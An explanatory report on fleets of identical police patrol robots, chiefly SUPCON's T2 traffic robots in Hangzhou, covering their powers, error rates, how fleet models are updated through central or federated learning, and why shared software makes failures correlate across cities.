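# Fleets of Identical Police Patrol Robots: Shared Faults, Drift, Collective Behaviour and Control

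## What patrol robots are on the streets, and what may they do?

A police patrol robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves through public space to do police work, with or without a human steering it. Over the past decade, police forces and city governments in China, the United States, Singapore, the Gulf and Greece have used them, some for a few weeks and others as regular equipment. Today's models mostly watch, warn and report. They look for riders without helmets, check faces or number plates against a list, or stream video to a control room, and a human officer takes any further action.

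The early trials usually involved one robot at one site. In 2026 a Chinese manufacturer began to supply the same model to several cities. Robots of one design that share software or a control system form a fleet, whichever city they serve. A flaw in the shared software, or an intruder in the shared control system, can affect every city that bought the model. The possible harm depends on what the robots do today and how much of it they do without human involvement.

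### Robots and degrees of autonomy

Lawyers disagree about what a robot is. *Regulating Police Robots*, a legal survey by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, adopts the "sense-think-act" test, under which a robot takes in the world through sensors, processes what it senses, and then acts on the world. The test is deliberately broad. It covers a remotely piloted drone, a surgical system, a self-driving car, and a machine that drives up to a cyclist and speaks. It arguably excludes a fixed street camera with face recognition, which senses and processes but can only pass a picture to someone else.

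The same survey defines autonomy as the extent to which a robot can pursue a goal without human intervention. The lowest level is teleoperation, in which a remote operator drives the robot. Bomb-disposal robots mostly work this way, and so would the robot dogs that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement plans to buy from the American company Boston Dynamics for up to $2 million. According to HuffPost Greece's *Ρομποτικοί σκύλοι στην υπηρεσία της ασφάλειας*, the agency wants remote-controlled machines that can inspect a building before its officers go in. In assisted teleoperation, a person still drives, but software helps, for instance by stopping the robot before it hits an obstacle.

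At higher levels of autonomy, under shared or supervisory control, the robot carries out a task such as travelling to a given spot while an operator watches and can override it. Under executive control, the operator sets only a high-level goal and the robot works out how to meet it. Some robots already patrol this way without any human supervision.

Isaacs and colleagues add that one robot may fall at several points on this scale, driven by a person for one task and patrolling autonomously for another. This matters in police work because moving about, accusing someone and punishing them are separate acts. For example, a robot can cross a junction unaided but have no part in deciding who is fined.

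### SUPCON's T2 in Hangzhou

The best-documented fleet is made up of T2s, traffic robots from SUPCON Information, a technology firm in Hangzhou, eastern China. The fullest account in English is AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report based largely on an interview with Cao Hui, head of SUPCON's centre for unmanned systems. People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) adds the police's account. Development began in June 2025. The team studied 28 junctions, collected more than 1,200 hours of traffic data and made four rounds of major upgrades. Wang and Li's *“杭警智行”交管机器人升级版上岗* (2026) reports that Hangzhou had a single robot on the street in late 2025. On 1 May 2026, the city's traffic police put 15 on duty around the West Lake scenic area and the main shopping districts.

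The T2 stands 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and rolls on four wheels. It carries cameras, radar and an onboard computer. Its seven-jointed arms make standard traffic-police gestures in time with the traffic lights, and it uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to answer questions about directions. An emergency function connects passers-by with the local police. Cao told Reuters that the robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and move between pre-set positions at a junction without remote control, while police teams can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. The T2's movement is therefore close to executive control, with a supervisor available.

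The robot's vision software looks for four offences: riding without a helmet, carrying a passenger on an e-bike, stopping over a marked line, and crossing on foot against the signal. When it detects one, the robot speaks to the person, referring to them by their clothes. Luo and Li (2026), in *劝导交通违法23万余次 这位“交警”又有新技能*, heard a robot at one junction ask a man in grey to move back behind the stop line. If the person has not complied after three reminders, the system records the offence and sends the record to an early warning centre at the city's traffic police. This procedure suits people standing still at a red light, but a rider who goes straight through has probably left before the third reminder.

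The T2 detects, warns and reports by itself, but has no power to arrest. Popa (2026), in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, explains that the robot does not issue penalties or detain anyone, but forwards a file to the centre, where a person decides what happens next.

According to SUPCON, nearly 50 of these robots were working in about eight cities across three provinces in August 2026, including the 15 in Hangzhou. The company expected to have close to 200 by the end of the year. News coverage in October and November gave no newer count, so it is unclear whether the fleet has grown as planned.

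SUPCON also reported that the Hangzhou robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings by August and had helped to cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and stop-line crossing by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify either number, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not answer its request for comment. In September, LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026) cited city traffic police figures of more than 230,000 warnings since 1 May, over 11,000 services to the public, and a 30 to 50% reduction in officers' rush-hour workload at the main junctions. The police warning count is broadly consistent with SUPCON's, though both presumably come from the robots' own logs.

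The number of warnings measures only how active the robots are, and the hourly rate has varied. *People's Daily* reported 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours of service, or about 39 an hour. That is about 43 hours for each of the 15 robots, or roughly five working days, so the figure probably covers the May holiday. If all 15 had worked the nine hours a day that Luo and Li report, the average from launch to mid-September would be only about 12 an hour. Riders may have started to behave better, but the holiday crowds had also left, and some robots may have been off the road for days.

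The claimed 40% fall has a similar weakness. Reuters reported no comparison with junctions that had no robot, so it is hard to separate the robot's effect from the effects of the season or the officers who work beside it. Officials have also had reason to publicise good news. The Hangzhou government's *Robot traffic police deployed in Hangzhou* (2026) credits some of the attention to a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who promoted the robots on social media.

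### What "over 95% accuracy" leaves open

SUPCON says the T2 recognises violations with over 95% accuracy, but that figure doesn't show how many of the 170,000 warnings were mistaken. Accuracy usually means the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly. Most people at a junction have done nothing wrong, so even a low error rate among them could make more than one warning in twenty a mistake. If SUPCON instead meant the share of warnings that were correct, which statisticians call precision, fewer than 8,500 were wrong.

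Suppose 2,000 riders pass a robot and 100 of them have no helmet. The robot detects 95% of the riders without helmets and wrongly flags 5% of the 1,900 who wear one, so it gives 95 correct warnings and 95 false ones. It classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 riders correctly, which is an accuracy of 95%. A robot that never gave a warning would have the same accuracy, because 1,900 of the riders wear helmets. Accuracy therefore doesn't show that half of the first robot's warnings are wrong.

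In general, let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of passers-by who are committing the offence, *s* the share of offenders whom the robot detects, and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of innocent people whom it flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

With *s* at 95% and *f* at 5% throughout, the result depends heavily on how common the offence is:

| Riders without a helmet, out of 2,000 | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are false |
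|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (30%) | 570 | 70 | 11% |
| 100 (5%) | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 60 (3%) | 57 | 97 | 63% |
| 20 (1%) | 19 | 99 | 84% |

These numbers are invented, and the T2 may do far better. If it wrongly flagged only one helmeted rider in 200, about 91% of its warnings in the 5% case would be correct. SUPCON's single figure is consistent with all of these possibilities. Distinguishing between them would require the false-alarm rate for each offence, preferably broken down by weather, since strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the cameras and radar.

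The table shows that the more a robot deters offences, the larger the share of its warnings that are false. If warnings really did cut helmetless riding by 40%, from 5% of riders to 3%, that share would rise from 50% to 63% with no change in the software.

The three reminders are not independent checks, because software that mistakes a pale helmet for a bare head once is likely to make the same mistake a few seconds later, in the same light and from the same angle. The person at the early warning centre can catch the error if they look at the image instead of trusting the label. For now, a mistaken reminder only embarrasses a rider for a moment, which is a large part of why a city can tolerate not knowing the error rate.

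### The American record

While the Chinese fleet grew, many American programmes closed. The news outlet Proof News contacted contract holders and searched press reports to count deployments of security robots, and published the result with 404 Media. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* lists at least 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which have ended. NPR's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) reported the count in August. The count includes private security, for example at shopping centres and office campuses, as well as police work, so it describes the private security market as much as policing. Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company, held the most contracts and had most of the cancellations.

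The programmes ended for different reasons. New York's mayor had a Knightscope robot patrol the Times Square subway station at night, but the city let the pilot expire in 2024, by which time the robot was reportedly sitting unused in an empty shop. San Antonio's airport tested one for a month that same year. The airport turned down a one-year lease at $21,000 because the robot had trouble scanning badges and finding its way, and did not respond efficiently to a door alarm. Dublin, Ohio, began a two-year pilot with a robot patrolling a downtown park but stopped it in May 2026, after less than ten months. A city spokeswoman said the robot had identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests.

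Daxbot, a company in Oregon, had little more success. The city of Salem used three of its robots to deter trespassers in a parking garage, where they recorded number plates and shared data with the police. The pilot ended after three months because the money ran out. Complaints about the garage have since fallen sharply, but the police cannot tell whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices caused the drop. At a campus in Tempe, Arizona, Daxbots used to tell people to leave. A regular visitor noticed that they later only stopped, turned towards him and rolled slowly on, before disappearing from the campus altogether. Daxbot now uses its robots to survey pavements for accessibility. Knightscope has bought a firm that provides human guards.

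Physical mishaps were few but well publicised. In 2016 a Knightscope robot ran over a toddler's foot at a shopping centre, which the company called a freak accident. The next year another rolled into a fountain in Washington.

Knightscope claimed that its K5 robot cut crime reports by 46% and raised arrests by 27% in Huntington Park, California. Isaacs and colleagues advise readers to take this "with a large grain of salt". The city's police chief could point to few arrests that the robot had made possible, although it had helped police investigate vandalism of the robot. SUPCON's 40% figure is the same type of claim, also made by a supplier.

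The T2 may not fail as the K5 did, because its job is narrower. It stands at junctions where people break a few simple rules all day, and a camera can check those rules. The robot in Dublin had to find crime in a park that may have had almost none. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI systems can do well in narrow circumstances and "miserably" outside the data on which they were trained, which would favour the T2. However, the T2 squad had been at work for under four months when SUPCON published its results, less time than Dublin's pilot ran before the city gave up. Those results also came from SUPCON, whereas in the American cases the customer often judged how well the robot had worked.

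### Other makes, other countries

The T2 is one of several models in China. In *交警机器人在20多个城市上岗，现场看它如何指挥交通*, Zhao and He (2026) reported in August that traffic-police robots were on duty in more than 20 cities, but did not name a maker. In Shanghai, two humanoids from another firm, SkyEnGen, direct traffic near an exhibition centre as auxiliary police, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* (2026). Hangzhou no longer relies on a single make. At the city's marathon on 1 November, Hangxing No.2, a humanoid from the local company DEEP Robotics, joined a patrol team, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (2026). A T2 in Hangzhou therefore belongs to the same fleet as a T2 in another province, but the robot at the next junction may belong to a different one.

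Some of these robots work with fewer officers present than the T2 does. Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026) reports that a humanoid in Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, has directed vehicles and warned offenders since March with no officer on site. HuffPost Greece's *Ρομπότ τροχονόμος στη Κίνα* describes a pilot in Changsha in which the robot handles routine patrol and traffic direction alone, and the system calls officers for accidents and quarrels.

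Shenzhen has gone furthest in combining types of robot. Its robot police station in the Bantian neighbourhood puts humanoids, wheeled robots, robot dogs, drones and driverless patrol cars into a single system. The system is meant to follow set routes, pick out suspicious behaviour, search for missing people and respond to alarms. Fraza's *Роботи-поліцейські почали патрулювати вулиці Шеньчженя* finds no sign that the machines may detain anyone or use force. "Suspicious behaviour" is much vaguer than a missing helmet, so false alarms are harder to define, let alone count. Chinese internet users have worried more about the data that police robots collect, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Powered Robot Police Deployed in Chinese Cities Raise Privacy Concerns* (2026).

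There is less evidence from outside China, and some of it comes from exhibitions. Dubai Police showed the latest version of its DPR2, a driverless four-wheeled patrol vehicle, at the World Police Summit in 2026. Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (2026) lists face recognition, number-plate recognition and software that looks for fights, thefts and people with knives. When the vehicle detects something, it alerts the operations room, which can send officers. In 2021 Singapore tried using robots to police minor public offences, such as smoking where it is forbidden. The municipal police in Athens bought robot dogs in the summer of 2026, used them for fire patrols on Lycabettus hill and also use some to search for missing people, according to Ta Nea's *Ο νέος «τετράποδος» αστυνομικός της Αθήνας δεν τρώει, δεν κουράζεται* (2026).

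American interest has continued despite the cancellations. *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (2026) reports that police in Raleigh, North Carolina, are considering driverless cars that would follow preset routes downtown and stream live video to the department's crime centre.

### The distance to a robot that can stop someone

Neither the T2 nor the DPR2 stops or searches people. The T2 uses its arms for signalling, and its maker says the robot is meant to give people a timely reminder instead of a later punishment. Police have rarely used robots to apply force. The most notable case was in Dallas in 2016, when officers killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. They used that robot as a tool in a single emergency, which is very different from deploying a patrol robot that might decide by itself to block someone's path.

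Robots are getting closer to being physically able to detain people. In October 2026 the Chinese company Unitree unveiled the H2-X, a humanoid that it pitches for security and rescue work, including shielding a person from an attack and lifting the front of a car. A robot that strong could hold someone, but its strength would not help with the harder problem of deciding whom to hold. In the example of the 2,000 riders, a robot with the power to stop people would have stopped 95 who had done nothing wrong.

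A robot can also contribute to a stop without touching anybody. If a DPR2 matches a face to a wanted list and the operations room sends a car, human officers stop the person because of the match. If the match is wrong, they stop an innocent person, and may have little evidence besides the alert.

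## In what sense are a fleet's robots identical, and how do they learn?

If a robot in one city mistakes a pale helmet for a bare head, a robot of the same make in another city may well make the same mistake. Whether it does depends on which parts the two robots have in common. Makers also update their robots after delivery, and only some ways of updating keep a fleet identical.

### Seven layers of identity

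*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in robots built on large AI models, divides such a robot into seven components. Perception software turns sensor signals into a description of the scene, and a planner breaks the task into steps. The policy, a learned or programmed rule, then picks an action based on what the robot senses. Three more components convert the action into joint movements, drive the motors and pass messages between the parts. The seventh covers everything outside the body, such as cloud services and stored memory.

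That scheme follows a signal through one robot. Comparing two robots requires a different list, which includes the people in charge and a separate entry for the weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine its behaviour. Engineers can copy weights exactly from one robot to another.

Suppose a T2 in Hangzhou and a T2 in a second city run the same release of SUPCON's software. The alert thresholds below and everything about the second robot are invented.

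| Layer | T2 in Hangzhou | T2 in a second city | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | T2 with an added noise-cancelling microphone | T2 as first delivered | Partly |
| Software version | Latest release | Latest release | Yes |
| Weights | Latest vision model | Latest vision model | Yes |
| Local settings | Map of its own junction; warns at 60% certainty | Map of its own junction; warns at 80% certainty | No |
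| Memory of past events | Records since May | Records since August | No |
| Control platform | Hangzhou police system | Another force's system | No |
| Human supervisors | Hangzhou officers | Another force's officers | No |

Both robots have the same weights, so if they were shown the same picture of a rider in a pale helmet, they would calculate the same chance that the rider's head is bare. If both wrongly put that chance at 70%, only the Hangzhou robot would give a warning.

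Weights are the easiest layer to check. An engineer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights file on each robot, and if the fingerprints match, the files are identical for practical purposes. The T2 has at least two trained models, one for vision and one for conversation, so a full check would need a fingerprint for each.

Hardware varies even among robots of the same model. Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*, recorded how people at three sites steered cheap robot arms of the same model. The average position of one wrist joint differed by about 102 degrees between two of the sites, and the ranges did not overlap. The researchers attribute the gap to how each site calibrated its arm and to its operators' habits. A patrol robot could have a similar problem with its cameras, since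 a slight tilt would shift the stop line in the image.

Robots in the same squad can have different settings. Xinhua's *China's robot police patrol cities during Labor Day holiday* (2026) describes the Hangzhou robots as tailored to their locations, with those at West Lake giving directions to visitors and those at major junctions looking for offences.

Control platforms probably differ between cities, too. Zhejiang Online's *“杭警智行”交管机器人亮相全国舞台* (2026) reports that Hangzhou's robots exchange data with the traffic police's digital duty room. An officer said this made many eyes work as one. In the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, an executive at AiMOGA, a rival maker, said police robots sold abroad would have to fit local law-enforcement IT systems. If the same is true between Chinese cities, each force has its own platform, although a supplier could still run shared servers behind those platforms.

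A robot's name and appearance are poor guides to any of this. Tongxiang, a smaller city in the same province as Hangzhou, put an upgraded traffic robot called Tongtong on duty in November 2026. Wei and Gu (2026), in *升级版机器人交警“上岗”世界互联网大会乌镇峰会*, list abilities much like those of Hangzhou's robots: it plans its own route around a junction, avoids obstacles, answers questions and warns riders without helmets. They do not name the maker, so Tongtong may or may not share software with the T2. Tongtong also kept its name when its base went from three wheels to four.

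### A frozen model, replaced at intervals

In the simplest update scheme, the maker trains a model, tests it and installs the same file on every robot. The weights then stay frozen until the next release. The robots may record what they see, and engineers may use the recordings to train the next version.

The maker sees whatever recordings the police pass on. Before approving a release, a police force or an outside tester can examine the exact version that will go into service. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of AI in robots, notes that updating in batches allows independent validation between versions. The fleet runs a mixture of versions while an update spreads, and has the same weights throughout once every robot has installed it.

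The upgrade of Hangzhou's robots in September 2026 looks like an example of this scheme. According to Luo and Li, it reached the whole squad of 15. Wang and Li, who give the fullest account of the changes, report that the robots gained a directional microphone that filters out street noise and a language model with traffic knowledge, which lets them ask a follow-up question when a tourist is vague. The robots can now answer in English as well as Chinese, and show maps and weather on the chest screen.

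The upgrade also changed how the robots move. Before September, each robot faced roughly one direction and missed what happened on the other sides of the junction. Wang and Li watched an upgraded robot face east to send e-bikes back behind the line, then turn west to hurry pedestrians across. Better positioning software lets the robots plan their own routes between posts, and they can stay longer where more people are breaking the rules.

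One decision therefore changed the hardware, software and at least one trained model of a whole squad. Neither pair of reporters mentions a change to the vision software that recognises offences, so the error rate may be the same. The number of warnings may still rise, because a robot that can turn round sees more riders. Anyone comparing warnings before and after September would have to allow for that.

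Huang Wei, who heads the Hangzhou traffic police's technology unit, told Wang and Li that every step of the upgrade came from feedback on the street. He could mean that engineers used footage for training, or equally that officers complained about robots mishearing tourists and someone bought a better microphone. The reporters do not say how the update reached the robots or who approved it. There is also no report that T2s in other cities received it, so the fleet may have been running at least two versions since September.

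### Central fleet learning from pooled data

Fleet learning uses the experience of many robots to update a model that they all run. In the centralized form, the robots send their recordings to one server, which trains a shared policy and sends the new weights back. The updated robots collect more experience, and the cycle repeats.

The largest recent demonstration is *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), published in October, which used up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots. They worked at tables, folding T-shirts, assembling stools, arranging flowers, charging phones and packing phones into boxes. People first taught them through demonstrations and corrections. After that, the robots learned only from their own attempts:

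1. A robot tries the task. An operator marks the attempt as a success or a failure and resets the table.
2. Successful attempts from all the robots go into a shared store.
3. After a failure, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end. It searches the store for successful attempts that passed through a similar moment, judging by the camera images and joint positions.
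4. The server trains the policy to copy what the successful robots did at those moments, and gives extra practice to moments that failures keep pointing to. It never copies the failed actions.
5. The new policy goes back into use while collection continues.

The researchers tested each result 120 times on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. Averaged over the five tasks, success rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, well above the rate for people doing the same tasks by remote control. Success at packing a phone, which takes two to three minutes, rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots.

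Smaller fleets gained less. Sixteen robots reached 86.7% on phone packing, and eight robots ended below the starting point. When 16 robots were trained on all successes equally, without the search for relevant ones, the rate fell to 64.2%, 15 percentage points below the starting point. Sending out new weights every 100 training steps instead of every 500 gave 75.0%, also below the starting point. A central scheme would deliver such a decline to every robot it updates.

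Other groups have achieved similar gains with fewer robots. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots for eight tasks, including restocking groceries, brewing tea and mixing cocktails. The policy learned from the robots' successes and failures and from occasional human interventions. It reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world practice.

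*π∗0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes a training method that works in rounds. The company deploys a policy, collects the robots' attempts and human corrections, and trains a second model to estimate which actions brought the task closer to success. It then retrains the policy to favour those actions. The resulting robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested its own version of this method on phone packing. After a single round, it scored 75.0%, slightly below the starting policy. This is weak evidence of how well the original works, because a rival ran the test and the method is meant for repeated rounds.

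Whoever runs the training server can see everything the robots record. Each attempt at packing a phone produced 1.58 gigabytes of data, with one attempt roughly every four minutes. At that rate, 200 patrol robots would send about 43 terabytes of street footage in a nine-hour day.

Approving a model that keeps learning is harder than approving a frozen one, because new versions appear continually. In the 96-robot experiment, operators judged attempts and monitored safety, but nobody reviewed each version of the weights separately before it went into use. The robots stay nearly identical, although some may briefly run an older version. Cloud servers computed the robots' actions in that experiment, so the robots did not carry the weights themselves. The T2 recognises offences with its onboard computer, so each robot presumably has its own copy of the vision model, and one that misses an update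 would keep using the older version.

It is unclear how well these results would carry over to policing. An operator can see at a glance whether the phone is in the box, but a rider who moves back after a warning may have been over the line or may have obeyed a mistaken warning. The rider's reaction is therefore a poor label for training. Officers at Hangzhou's early warning centre could supply better labels, but they receive only the cases still unresolved after three reminders.

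### Federated learning

A city may not want to send footage of its streets to a company, or the law may forbid it. Federated learning lets each city keep its footage and send only the changes to the model. A server sends the current weights to every city. Each city trains its copy on local recordings and returns the result with a count of the examples it used. The server then combines the copies and starts the next round.

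The usual way to combine them is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. If city *k* has *n<sub>k</sub>* examples and its local training produces the weights *w<sub>k</sub>*, then the new shared weights for *K* cities are

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k$$

The fraction is the city's share of all the data, so a city with more data has more influence. Suppose one large city and seven small ones share a model, and a higher value of one weight makes the robots more likely to mistake a pale helmet for a bare head. The weight starts at 0. Training raises it to +1 in the large city and lowers it to −1 in each small city.

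| | Examples | Share of data | Weight after local training | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large city | 6,500 | 65% | +1 | +0.65 |
| Each small city | 500 | 5% | −1 | −0.05 |
| All eight cities | 10,000 | 100% | | +0.65 − 0.35 = **+0.30** |

The shared weight rises to +0.30, although training in seven of the eight cities lowered it. If every city counted equally, it would have fallen to −0.75. If local training gave the same values in the next round, the average would be +0.30 again, however often the small cities retrained.

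Weighting each city by its amount of data is reasonable if the aim is to make the fewest mistakes over all the images, since most of them come from the large city. But riders in a small city then encounter a robot tuned to the large city's streets. The formula also counts examples rather than inhabitants, so a police force could gain influence by recording more. On SUPCON's August figures, Hangzhou had 15 of nearly 50 robots. If every robot recorded the same amount, Hangzhou would have about 30% of the data, too little to outweigh the other cities' data if all of it had an equally strong effect in the opposite direction.

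Real models have millions or billions of weights, and hardly any has such a clear meaning. Averaging them works only if the local copies stay close to their common starting point. Duan and colleagues tested this with eight simulated sites, each training on five of 40 tasks. A model already trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data succeeded 97.5% of the time after federated training, against 97.0% after ordinary training on pooled data. A smaller model, previously trained on only about 100 hours, succeeded 75.25% of the time, against 90.0% with pooled data. It had to change much more to learn the tasks, so the eight copies became too different to average well. *ForgeVLA* (2026) describes the same difficulty as especially severe in robotics, because tasks, bodies and surroundings vary so much.

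When real robot arms stacked coloured cubes, even the stronger model did worse with federated training than with pooled training. With two sites, it succeeded in 55.0% of trials with federated training and 70.8% with pooled training. With three sites, the figures were 43.3% and 67.8%. The arms usually reached for the right cube but then failed to grip it firmly or place it precisely, which fits the differences in calibration. This problem might matter less for a traffic robot that mostly watches and talks than for one that has to grip things.

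Federated training had one clear advantage. When the researchers swapped the positions of objects in the simulation, the stronger model succeeded in 43.25% of trials after federated training, compared with 22.5% after pooled training. They tentatively suggest that each site memorises its own layouts, and that averaging cancels much of what only one site has memorised. This could help a robot that moves between junctions.

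These are laboratory results in a young field. *Co-VLA* (2026) calls federated training of such robot models underexplored, and *Federated Subspace Guided Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation for Non-IID Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2026) observes that most training methods still assume engineers can pool the data. The second paper also distinguishes federated training from one-shot merging, in which engineers combine finished models once. Research on policy merging applies one-shot merging to robot fleets. Federated training has to handle copies that keep changing between mergers.

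The footage stays in the city, which protects it but makes approval harder. The server's operator can test the averaged model but cannot see the recordings that shaped it, and a city that tests the model on its own streets cannot tell why it has changed. The robots are identical after each round as long as every city installs the average and does not modify it.

Cities could also share only part of the model and keep the rest local. In the simulation, this raised the smaller model's success rate from 75.25% to 85.75%, with each site tested on its own tasks. Without the local parts, the shared part failed every trial. A patrol fleet built this way would have no common model for anyone to approve.

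### Learning on each robot

A robot can also update its own weights from its own experience. The recordings of that experience can stay on the robot, so people may never see them. Unless the robot holds each change for review, the change takes effect without anyone's approval. Two robots that started as exact copies differ after their first separate update. If 200 robots each updated every night, a tester would have 200 new policies to examine every morning.

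Learning from one robot works to some extent. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested a single robot that practised with human corrections while most of its model stayed frozen. Its success rate at charging a phone rose from 60.0% to 75.8%, compared with 97.5% for a fleet of 16. However, training the whole model through human corrections on one robot could make it worse than before on the three hardest tasks. The researchers suspect that the model had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits, which did not help on other robots. Further training of any kind can also erase earlier skills or safeguards.

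A simulation suggests that separate learners can come to behave differently even when they share a design and a goal. In *Emergent interactions lead to collective frustration in robotic matter*, Bektas, Alsina and Rulands (2025) placed 200 simulated units of the same design on a ring, each with its own small neural network. Every unit had the goal of avoiding moves onto an occupied spot. When the ring was crowded, the units split into two nearly equal groups that moved in opposite directions, although this made collisions more common. The units started with different random weights, so they were never exact copies, and they are far simpler than any patrol robot.

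### Do police robots learn on duty?

Continual learning is training that continues after deployment on a changing stream of new data. There appears to be no public evidence that any police robot changes its own weights while in service, or that any police fleet uses central or federated learning of the kind tested in laboratories.

The closest claim comes from Shenzhen. HK01's *深圳機械人交警首次路口執勤* quotes the traffic police in Longgang district as saying that their robot uses the data it collects at junctions to keep training and to get better at recognising offences and warning people. The police did not say whether the training happens on the robot or at the maker's offices, how often the model's weights change, or who checks the result. Their statement could describe a robot that learns every night or one whose model stays fixed until engineers retrain it twice a year.

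Claims about other robots are vaguer. Računalniške novice's *Artificially intelligent traffic control robot* (2025) reported that Hangzhou's first robot "learns from real intersections", without further detail. In EHangzhou's *Hangzhou debuts first AI traffic officer* (2025), a local police officer said more specifically that the robot's gestures came from training on officers' real movements, but such training can all happen before a robot goes on duty. An executive at AiMOGA, which built a police robot for the city of Wuhu, argued in Xinhua's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* (2026) that only data from real use allows "rapid iteration". Makers clearly want this data, but that does not show that the robots learn by themselves.

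A dated list of fingerprints for each robot's weights would show whether the whole fleet is running the same frozen model. It is if the fingerprints change only on release days, and to the same value on every robot. If they change at other times or differ between robots, some robots are running a version that perhaps nobody has tested.

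## Why does one fault appear in many cities at once?

A fault appears in many cities at once when the robots there all depend on the same thing and it fails, such as a weights file, a software release, a data link or a room of remote operators. Engineers call this correlated failure. There appears to be no public report of a fault that hit patrol robots in several cities at once. Most of the evidence from real streets comes from robotaxi fleets, because they have had several such faults and American rules require their operators to report safety defects.

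### How bad a bad day can be

Suppose a fleet has *n* robots, and each has a probability *p* of failing on a given morning. Let *r* be the correlation between the failures of any two robots, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The average number of failures is *np*, whatever *r* is.

The spread around that average does depend on *r*. Each robot adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of robots adds *r* times as much. The variance is therefore

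$$\text{Var} = np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

The standard deviation is the square root of this. For 200 robots that each fail on 1% of mornings, it grows as follows:

| Correlation *r* | Average failures per morning | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 |

If the robots fail independently, a maintenance team can expect one or two broken robots on most mornings, and ten or more on only about one morning in 25,000. If the correlation *r* is 1, no robots fail on 99 mornings out of 100, on average, and all 200 fail on the other. A correlation of 0.3 is compatible with many patterns. In the simplest, a common cause determines whether the whole fleet works or fails on 30% of mornings, and the robots fail independently on the rest. All 200 would then fail together on about three mornings in 1,000, or roughly once a year.

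A larger fleet offers little protection against shared faults. If SUPCON's fleet grew from 50 robots to 200 and the robots failed independently, the standard deviation of the number of failures would fall from 1.4 times the average to 0.7 times. If failures had a correlation of 0.3 between robots, it would stay at about 5.5 times the average. The share of the 200 robots that failed would then vary as much as it would among three or four robots that failed independently.

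Nobody has published a value of the correlation *r* for a patrol fleet. It is below 1 even when robots have identical weights, because each robot sees a different street. Fog in Hangzhou doesn't affect a T2 in another province, for example. Differences in local settings, such as the alert threshold, also lower the correlation. The correlation is high when the trigger is widespread. A pale helmet that becomes fashionable across the country could cause errors in robots everywhere within a few weeks, and a faulty software release could do so in a day.

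### One person, misread everywhere

Correlation also affects who suffers from mistakes. Suppose 10,000 innocent people each pass one robot in each of eight cities, and the robots in each city wrongly flag 5% of them. The cities may have eight systems that err independently, or one shared system that classifies each person the same way everywhere.

| Cities that wrongly flag a person | People, with eight independent systems | People, with one shared system |
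|---|---|---|
| None | 6,634 | 9,500 |
| One | 2,793 | 0 |
| Two | 515 | 0 |
| Three to seven | 58 | 0 |
| All eight | 0 | 500 |

Both columns contain 4,000 wrong flags. The independent systems spread them over about 34% of the people, and the chance that all eight wrongly flag a given person is about 4 in 100 billion. The shared system puts all of them on the same 5% of the people.

The same fault can affect one person repeatedly, even within a single city. A delivery rider in Hangzhou may pass several T2s in a day, all with the same vision model, so if one misreads the rider's helmet, the others are likely to misread it too. Face recognition has the same problem, since someone who resembles a person on a wanted list may be wrongly matched in each city they visit.

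This is a case of algorithmic monoculture, which *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. People usually compare it to planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. The paper shows that monoculture can do harm even without a disaster. In its model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. If both use the same ranking, the second firm gets the runner-up from a list that may have missed good candidates. If it made its own assessment, it would have another chance to find them.

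They prove that, however accurate human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though the firms would hire better people overall if both used human evaluators. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

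The theorem has little direct application to police forces, because they don't compete for suspects. A fresh assessment is still valuable to them, though. They can get one from an officer at Hangzhou's early warning centre who looks carefully at the image, but not from a second T2 at the next junction.

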